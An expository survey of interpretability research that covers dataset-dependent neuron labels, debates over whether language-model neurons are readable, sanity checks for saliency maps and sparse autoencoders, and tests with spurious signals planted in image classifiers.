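Real examples avoid the problems of synthetic images, but they depend on the dataset they come from. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described the resulting "interpretability illusion" in BERT, a Google language model. The sentences that most strongly activated a given direction in the model seemed to share one clear meaning. When the researchers took the sentences from another dataset, the same direction seemed to have a different but equally clear meaning.

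Suppose a unit's activation is $2a + 2b$, where $a = 1$ if a sentence names a musician and $b = 1$ if it contains a date. In a collection of contracts with many dates and no musicians, the strongest examples all contain dates. In a collection of undated concert reviews, they all name musicians. Two researchers, each using one collection, could confidently label the unit as detecting dates or musicians, but neither would expect it to respond most strongly to sentences with both, such as those in a musician's biography. The researcher with the contracts could discover the mistake by adding a different kind of text, but not by adding more contracts.

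This finding was one of several that turned researchers away from individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list it alongside the observations that many neurons respond to several unrelated inputs and that automatically generated descriptions of neurons often fit poorly.

### Curve detectors

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked beyond the strongest examples for one family of units in Inception-V1. The units appeared to detect curved edges, each at its own preferred angle. Feature visualisations and photographs suggested this interpretation, and the team then ran tests that could have refuted it.

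Researchers studying curve detectors drew artificial curves and found that the units responded to those too. When they rotated an image that activated one detector, its response faded and the detector for the next angle began to respond. They examined the weights feeding into the units and found a recognisable method for assembling a curve from simpler edges. They also traced the connections from the curve detectors to units that combine curves into circles. Finally, they set the weights of new curve detectors by hand, using only their understanding of how the originals worked.

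The rotation test measures how the response falls off as the input moves away from the ideal, which a unit's strongest examples do not show. In a follow-up article, the team also hand-sorted photographs from across one detector's range of activation, including the weak responses. Together these tests make a strong case, but a curve is easy to draw and rotate, and there is no equally simple way to vary a concept such as "dog" or "irony" by measured amounts.

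### The cat-and-car neuron

*Zoom In* also described a unit that was harder to explain. It responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to unrelated features. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. If that is right, the features that share a neuron need not be related, and researchers must separate them, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, before they can study the network.

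In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the earlier essay, rejected this interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. He argues that the field, including himself, misread the evidence, but he presents the new essay as a working hypothesis.

Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about the essay, describes how Cammarata re-examined the cat-and-car neuron. Older visualisation methods produced images that activated a neuron as strongly as possible, and because the training data contained so many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appeared in the images whether or not the neuron responded to them. Cammarata's team instead forced the synthetic image to activate the network along the same path as real photographs, which addresses the weakness that Geirhos and colleagues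 had found. The team also looked at the inputs that suppress the neuron most.

They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. The pointed face of a fox, a flame, the front of a car and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The flame and the spray are the best evidence, because they share an outline with the cats and cars but little else. The higher standard set by the curve detectors would also require plain drawings of a V at different angles and widths to activate the neuron to a predictable degree.

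Cammarata reinterprets a second example from *Zoom In* in a similar way. The network appeared to spread a car feature across several dog neurons, and the team thought it was stored there for later units to recover. He now reports that no later unit uses that combination. According to Leiphone, his team traced the connections, switched some of them off, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera. Both dogs and cars can fit that description when seen from the front.

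He also tested the idea that networks resort to superposition when they run out of space. Leiphone reports that he reduced the layer containing the curve detectors from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Under superposition, each of the ten units should have responded to a mix of unrelated features. Instead, all ten were understandable, but each covered a broader feature. For example, one unit for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This counts against superposition in that layer, although a broad label such as "curves and rings" is easier to satisfy than ten narrow ones.

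The deepest layers of the original Inception-V1 remain hard to interpret. Cammarata attributes this both to flaws in the network's design and to weak tools. He trained a version with modern improvements but the same size and training data. In its last layer, he found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none when researchers first studied the original. That figure therefore does not apply to the original network, which gave the field its examples.

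### The 90 per cent estimate

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. Most of their neurons are in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks that alternate with the attention layers. In current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or negative, and Cammarata treats these two poles separately because they may respond to different things. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

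He studies the neurons directly, without a sparse autoencoder, by examining the contexts in which they activate, the circuits that connect them to other neurons, and the way their responses develop during training. Many of the apparent mixtures turn out to follow a pattern he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's range of responses expands step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The training record is a crucial part of the evidence because people can find a chain of associations between almost any two ideas in hindsight, and the record can show whether the neuron really passed through the intermediate steps.

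Earlier studies gave much lower figures. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, published in 2023, found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by the most generous measure. In a one-layer model that Anthropic studied the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The models, tools and definition of success have all changed since, so the rise to 90 per cent does not measure progress in any one of them.

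The estimate also depends on how a job is defined, and especially on whether weak activations count, as Cammarata explains in a footnote. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. Counting these responses gives each neuron more jobs, though usually related ones. When Cammarata considered only strong activations in small samples, about 97 per cent of neurons had no arbitrary mixture of jobs.

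An auditor can define a neuron's "strong" activations as a fixed percentage, such as the top 3 per cent, or as all those above a fixed fraction of the neuron's maximum. If a neuron rarely comes close to its maximum, the top 3 per cent may include many moderate responses that the second definition leaves out.

Tools can also make a neuron's activations seem less related than they are. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred just before the word "boat", but the tool didn't show the connection because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata included an overall score mainly because early readers felt lost without one, and he warns against treating it as precise.

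### Whether the weak activations matter

Ignoring weak activations would be reasonable if the model hardly used them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in these blocks, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

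The team then traced what drives each neuron and how later neurons use its output, and grouped the results into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions predicted its behaviour. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since even a vague description would exclude most of it. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that such a replacement could repair. The result supports the descriptions only for strong activations.

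inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models. The post keeps the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and asks how many neurons a model needs for each token. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and largest models, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the figure also depends on what one counts. They had left one block, which processes every token, untouched. If its neurons count too, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent.

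A neuron in a specialised block receives only the tokens that the router sends there, so its strongest examples may look alike partly because the router has already sorted them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The post does not report this check for the model in the Goodfire study, where the choice of block depends much less on the token. Despite its title, the post also does not test the 90 per cent estimate, because a model could use many neurons at once even if each had a single function.

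The BERT illusion is also a reason to test descriptions on other kinds of text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used and whether the descriptions would still hold for unusual ones, such as nonsense, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards. Safety researchers care most about behaviour in such unfamiliar situations, where a description that is accurate for ordinary text could still fail.

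### What a neuron adds to the output

Top-activating examples show what makes a neuron respond, but not how the neuron affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention the name.

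Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports the view that neurons are readable, but it is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts in different contexts without ever contributing both at once. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so a clear label for one neuron rarely explains an answer.

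A model with clean neurons could still have superposition elsewhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The need for compression is much greater there than in the neurons. She argues that if the neurons also stored features this way, interference between features would create too much noise. Arora, Wu and colleagues add supporting evidence from circuits in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, which removes one reason for preferring those features.

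Other researchers doubt that readable neurons amount to an understandable model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes two more critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things, because someone can label a neuron without knowing how the model combines it with thousands of others to produce an answer.

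## Tests on networks with random weights

A heatmap over a photograph or a label for a neuron can look meaningful even if it has little to do with what the network learned. One way to test this is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones and produce the explanation again. If the two explanations look alike, the original cannot have explained what the network learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests based on this reasoning. A method that fails them may still show something real, such as the outlines in an image. But an engineer cannot use it to look for a fault in the weights if it produces the same picture for sound and random weights.

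### Random weights and shuffled labels

For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. After each step they drew a new heatmap and compared it with the original. This took 17 steps on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact.

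The label test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the heatmaps of a network trained on correct labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a 3 might be labelled as a 7. The second network is trained until it reproduces more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. It can do this only by memorising the training images, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The paper gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If randomising the diagnoses does not change the explanation, then the explanation shows nothing about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

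The team measured the similarity between two maps in four ways. They computed the rank correlation between the maps' pixel scores, once with signs and once with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of their edges.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test because its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed in the same way. In the label test, the guided backpropagation heatmaps changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

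After several steps of randomisation, heatmaps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, and their absolute values still correlated with the original ones. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost at once. A small example shows how both can happen. If four pixels have values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and randomisation changes the gradient from (2, −1, 3, −2) to (−1, 3, −2, −1), the products change from (0, 0, 3, −2) to (0, 0, −2, −1). A map of absolute values highlights the same two pixels both times, because the other two pixels are zero in the image, but the signs after randomisation depend on chance.

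Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues confirmed in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map, whatever the weights are. They also found that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

Integrated gradients therefore passes or fails depending on whether the map keeps the signs. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that two of the method's inventors made this point in a reply. The result for Grad-CAM also depends on the choice of measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed about as high as that of guided backpropagation, although Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing.

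### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sudden changes in brightness. It uses no network and no training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembles some saliency maps. Someone who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" can easily mistake the outline for the network's reason for choosing that label.

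Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why guided backpropagation behaves this way. They started with a network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. For a small patch $y$ of the image, guided backpropagation computes a multiple of

$$\sum_i \max(V_i, 0)\;\mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]\; w_i$$

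where $w_i$ is the $i$-th filter and $V_i$ is the weight that connects its response at this patch to the chosen class score. The middle factor is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 if it does not. Every filter that remains in the sum therefore points at least partly in the direction of the patch and has a positive weight. In all other directions the filters are random and cancel each other out. With enough filters, what is left is the patch itself, so the heatmap as a whole is approximately a copy of the image.

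Choosing a different class changes the weights $V_i$, but about half of them are still positive, and the sum stays the same. The plain gradient uses $V_i$ instead of $\max(V_i, 0)$. Positive and negative weights are then equally common, so the copies of the patch cancel too and only noise remains. Nie and colleagues estimate that for filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, on the order of a thousand filters are enough to copy the image with an error below 0.1.

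The result also applies to deeper random networks, but only partly to trained ones. Trained filters point in a limited range of directions, so patches that none of them respond to disappear from the picture. Many filters in the first layer of a trained network respond to changes in brightness, which would explain why plain areas disappear and outlines remain. Nie and colleagues tested guided backpropagation on VGG-16, a trained classifier, using a photograph of a tabby cat. The picture stayed almost the same when they switched to other, randomly chosen classes, while the plain gradient changed greatly.

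Convolution can produce outlines even without the changes that guided backpropagation makes. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides a single 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. Where the brightness is uniform, that pattern is the same around every pixel, so the gradient varies only where the brightness does.

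### Different tasks, different verdicts

According to Binder and colleagues, both Adebayo's team and a 2020 paper by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf suggested discarding methods that do badly in the weight test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld object that the failure may come from the images instead of the method. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so even a perfect heatmap of a trained network would highlight the digit. If the heatmap of a random network highlights it too, their similarity can't be used to judge the method. ImageNet photographs could have the same effect because they often show one object in the centre.

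Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a correct heatmap differs from an outline of everything in the picture. They cut off the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to distinguish them from whole digits. They added a rectangle or an empty circle to other digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from the same group of classes, so in this example only the espresso mattered for the label.

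In these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different heatmaps for trained and random networks. When a picture contained two objects, the trained network's heatmaps from both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label.

This refutes the broad claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the model. However, the evidence consists of example pictures, and it does not show that the method depends sufficiently on the model for ordinary classifiers. For a bird classifier, a random network produces almost the same heatmap. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient, since both methods pass on suitable tasks.

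### Noise gets excellent scores

A program that ignored the network and drew random dots would do very well in the weight test. Binder and colleagues show this for SSIM, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the patches' variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. Two maps of independent noise have an expected covariance of zero, so they count as almost completely different. This favours the plain gradient, which in deep ReLU networks varies from pixel to pixel much as noise does. A low similarity score therefore does not show whether a method responds to the weights or merely produces noisy maps.

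Binder and colleagues also found that the weight test gives different results from a test on the trained network. They blurred the regions that each heatmap ranked highest and measured how far the output for the class fell, averaging over 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Blurring creates unnatural images, so this ranking is not conclusive either. But it is based only on the network that people will use, without a comparison to a randomised network that has no practical use.

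If randomising a layer barely changes a network's decision, a faithful heatmap should barely change either. ResNet-34, for example, has skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one of its layers, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores.

Networks without skip connections have a weaker form of the same problem, because strong activations tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose two activations, 5 and 1, receive weights from the same normal distribution centred on zero. If the stronger activation makes a positive contribution, the weaker one makes a larger contribution only about 6 per cent of the time. A heatmap that follows the strong activations will therefore look similar before and after the weights are randomised. This argument works best when the lower layers are still intact,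 and it does not justify a method whose heatmap stays similar after every layer is randomised.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should respond to the weights, but they recommend using the test only to check whether it does, not to rank the methods that pass. A clear failure rules a method out for debugging a network of that kind, but a pass shows very little, because noise also passes. Sarpong and Commey warn that a method can pass both of the original tests and still be uninformative in practice.

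Researchers can also modify a method so that it passes these tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changes gradient times input and LRP to compare the gradients of all class scores, not just the chosen one, and to set some pixels to zero based on that comparison. Both methods then pass. The paper suggests that the maps may also have improved, but passing is not evidence of that.

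### Repairs to the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the advantage that noise gives a heatmap in the weight test. Their "smooth" version of the test averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it with another. They also randomise the network from the input upwards, so that no learned features remain in the lower layers. Smoothing made the gradient-based maps look much less sensitive to the weights. The largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16.

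Their "efficient" version randomises the whole network at once and does not compare the two heatmaps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original heatmap, $\hat e$ is the heatmap of the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. Entropy is low if most pixels have similar scores and high if the scores spread evenly over many values. A faithful method should give a positive $q$, on the assumption that a random network produces a less orderly heatmap.

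By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the original conclusion. No method was best on all the networks and datasets. In some settings, a random heatmap still ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of LRP, though only by small margins.

Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. A good test should give stable results under minor disturbances and react to serious ones. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, depending on the setting, and the new versions between 0.53 and 0.74. One of the new versions came first in all 16 settings, but often by a small margin.

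Every saliency method in the study produced at least slightly different maps when the weights changed, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all of them pass the yes-or-no test. Adebayo and colleagues had concluded that guided backpropagation fails it. Even a yes-or-no verdict therefore requires deciding how much change is enough. Despite criticism of using the test to rank methods, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still compares versions of a new method by how little their maps resemble the originals after randomisation, though it acknowledges the test's shortcomings and calls it a complementary tool.

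### Language models that have learned nothing

The same reasoning applies to the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in a language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia, a family of open models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used both the trained models and several random versions. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In another, they kept the learned embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomised the rest. They also used the models before any training.

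One control gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors. Explanations of features should be worthless in this case.

A language model wrote a description of each feature from its top-activating examples. It was then given texts with certain tokens marked and used only the description to predict whether those tokens activate the feature. On Heap and colleagues' scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. In the largest Pythia model, the score curves for the trained and random versions overlap across the layers, while the control stays close to 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random models about as well as those of trained models.

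The examples show how a random network can have describable features. In one random version, a feature responded to the token "Stark" in the place name Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and the name of the film character Tony Stark. The feature only detects this piece of text, but its automatic description makes it sound like a concept by mentioning people or entities with authority over something.

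Random weights do not erase the features in a network's input. If an activation vector is a sum of a few feature vectors, multiplying it by any matrix gives a sum of new vectors for the same features, which an SAE can still find. Heap and colleagues also saw signs in toy experiments that random networks can make their input look sparser than it was. They do not settle which effect matters more in transformers. In either case, the SAE may describe the random network faithfully, but a high score is not evidence of something the model learned.

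### What separates trained from random

Other studies found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, in which interpretability scores differed between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one. This fits their own results, where the gap was wider in the smallest Pythia model than in the larger ones. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on chess, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because a rare word often corresponds to a concept by itself, whereas a knight fork in chess depends on the relative positions of several pieces.

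They therefore looked for a measure of how abstract a feature is. They computed how a feature's total activation spreads over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds only to "small" has $H = 0$, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has $H = 3$. In trained models the average rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models it stayed low.

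A high value alone is not enough, because the control, whose features responded to many tokens without any pattern, had high values too. Only the trained model had features that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions. This combination is better evidence of learning than an average interpretability score, though Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

### Autoencoders that are half random

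A language model with random weights has no learned features to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether an SAE finds the right features in a model that does have them.

The first test used artificial data built from known features. Each activation vector had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200. When all features were equally common, three of four SAE types accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, recovered only 3. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that an SAE has found the features that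 generated the data.

Nobody knows the correct features for real models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with ones whose training they restricted. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder assigns a direction to each feature. The researchers froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they trained the decoder too, but kept each direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

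The table shows their results for BatchTopK in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality. Probing tests whether the one or five most relevant features are enough to recognise a concept, such as the sentiment of a text. Guessing would score 0.5 on this test. Editing tests whether changing some features alters one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without altering others.

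| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On automatic descriptions, the SAE with the nearly random decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90, where guessing would score 0.5. Some features of the SAEs that were not fully trained seemed abstract, such as one for expressions about future events and deadlines.

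Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, because they take the best baseline separately for each measure. The frozen decoder comes closest in probing but does badly in editing, where the nearly random decoder does well. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and they were significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and in 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that there is no difference.

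Another problem with the editing score is that an edit that does nothing would get about 0.5. The score averages how often the intended fact changes (about 0 for such an edit) and how often the other facts stay the same (about 1). In a later layer of Gemma, all the SAEs, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Their similar scores may only mean that none of the edits worked.

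The milder constraint, which keeps each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, also leaves more room for learning than "near random" suggests. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature, but a direction at the 0.8 limit can reach 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues tested a stricter limit of 0.95. The score for probing with one feature then fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the score for editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so the extra freedom does not explain most of the result.

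A defender of SAEs could reply that features carry meaning in groups rather than individually. Korznikov and colleagues answer that people label and manipulate features individually, and that trained SAEs have only a small advantage over the baselines when probes use five features. The best baseline was 3.0 to 7.9 per cent less accurate than the trained SAE, but the loss was 7 to 18 per cent when measured from the 0.5 accuracy that guessing achieves. The gap was also wider with five features than with one in five of the six settings, which gives some support to the claim that features carry meaning in groups.

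The team also compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, a model that processes images, by looking at pictures that activated each feature to different degrees. In two of the four layers, some trained features showed clearer concepts than the random ones. In the other two, many trained features were ambiguous, and it was not always easy to tell trained features from random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new kind of SAE also train all three handicapped versions on the same data and report the gap on each measure. A description score of 0.90 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but only slightly above the 0.88 achieved by an SAE whose directions stayed close to their random starting values.

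## Tests with a known flaw planted in the model

Nobody knows what an ordinary network relies on, so nobody can say whether a heatmap that highlights the sky behind a bird is right. Researchers therefore plant a flaw. They alter the training data so that the network depends on a feature they chose, confirm that it does, and then check whether an explanation reveals it. Unlike in a test with random weights, they know what a correct explanation should show.

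Many planted flaws are spurious signals, which predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task. Networks also learn spurious signals that nobody planted, such as the type of scanner that took an X-ray.

### Which bugs show up in heatmaps

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a small network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network distinguished empty skies from empty forests with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

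The team drew heatmaps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with an ideal map that gives all the credit to the background. On the SSIM measure of similarity, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. A second comparison used a target based on each method's own heatmap of the empty background. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78, which means adding an animal to the picture hardly changed the map.

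Heatmaps were much less useful for three other bugs. In one experiment, 10 per cent of the training images had the wrong label. The heatmaps for these images looked much like those from a network that had learned the correct labels, with SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99, and nobody could find the wrong labels by looking at them. The heatmaps may still have been faithful, since a network that has memorised a dog as a "bird" could be using the same parts of the dog.

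The next bug was an accidental reset of some weights. Guided backpropagation again failed to show it, as did several related methods. Finally, the team gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, animals or ImageNet photographs. The plain gradient's maps looked moderately similar to those from a network trained on clothing (SSIM 0.57 to 0.70), although the pixel rankings were unrelated.

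Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw dog photographs with the network's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The median ratings for a sound network were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a network that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the flawed network's maps highlighted unexpected parts of the image, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected networks with other bugs more firmly, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. People who could not recognise the breeds themselves might have paid more attention to the heatmaps.

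### Known and unknown signals

In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew that the background was the problem. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considers an engineer who receives a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

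The team used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of a single class. For example, the tag appeared only on the hand X-rays of children before puberty. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they calculated a spurious score:

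$$P\big(f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f$ gives the predicted class, $x$ is an image without the signal, $x^{+}$ is the same image with the signal added, and $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. If the network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to other age groups, and 180 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added, the score is 0.9. The team called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if the score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

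They then compared heatmaps using SSIM, treating values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious network on an image with the signal, and an ideal map of the signal | The method shows the flaw |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal networks on an image without the signal | The method gives no warning of an unknown flaw |
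| False alarm | Normal and spurious networks on an image with the signal | The method may make a normal network look flawed |

For the hand X-rays, the averages were as follows:

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
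| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods showed the tag when the image contained it. The known-signal scores were somewhat lower for knees (0.47 to 0.76) and higher for dogs (0.71 to 0.88), and the stripe gave similar results. No method scored above 0.35 for the blur on any of the three datasets, even though the networks relied on it just as heavily.

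However, a highlighted tag does not prove that the network uses it. The team also compared the heatmaps of normal networks with the ideal map of the tag. On hand X-rays, their similarity scores were between 0.46 and 0.61, not far below those of the spurious networks. On dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps matched the tag slightly better (0.76) than the spurious network's (0.71).

The evidence on unknown signals is harder to interpret. Guided backpropagation produced similar maps for spurious and normal networks when the tag was absent, so it did little to reveal the flaw. The other methods scored below 0.4, which on the team's scale means their maps did differ. But two normal networks would also produce somewhat different maps, and an engineer with only the flawed network cannot make the comparison. Asking people is a better way to test whether they notice that something is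 wrong.

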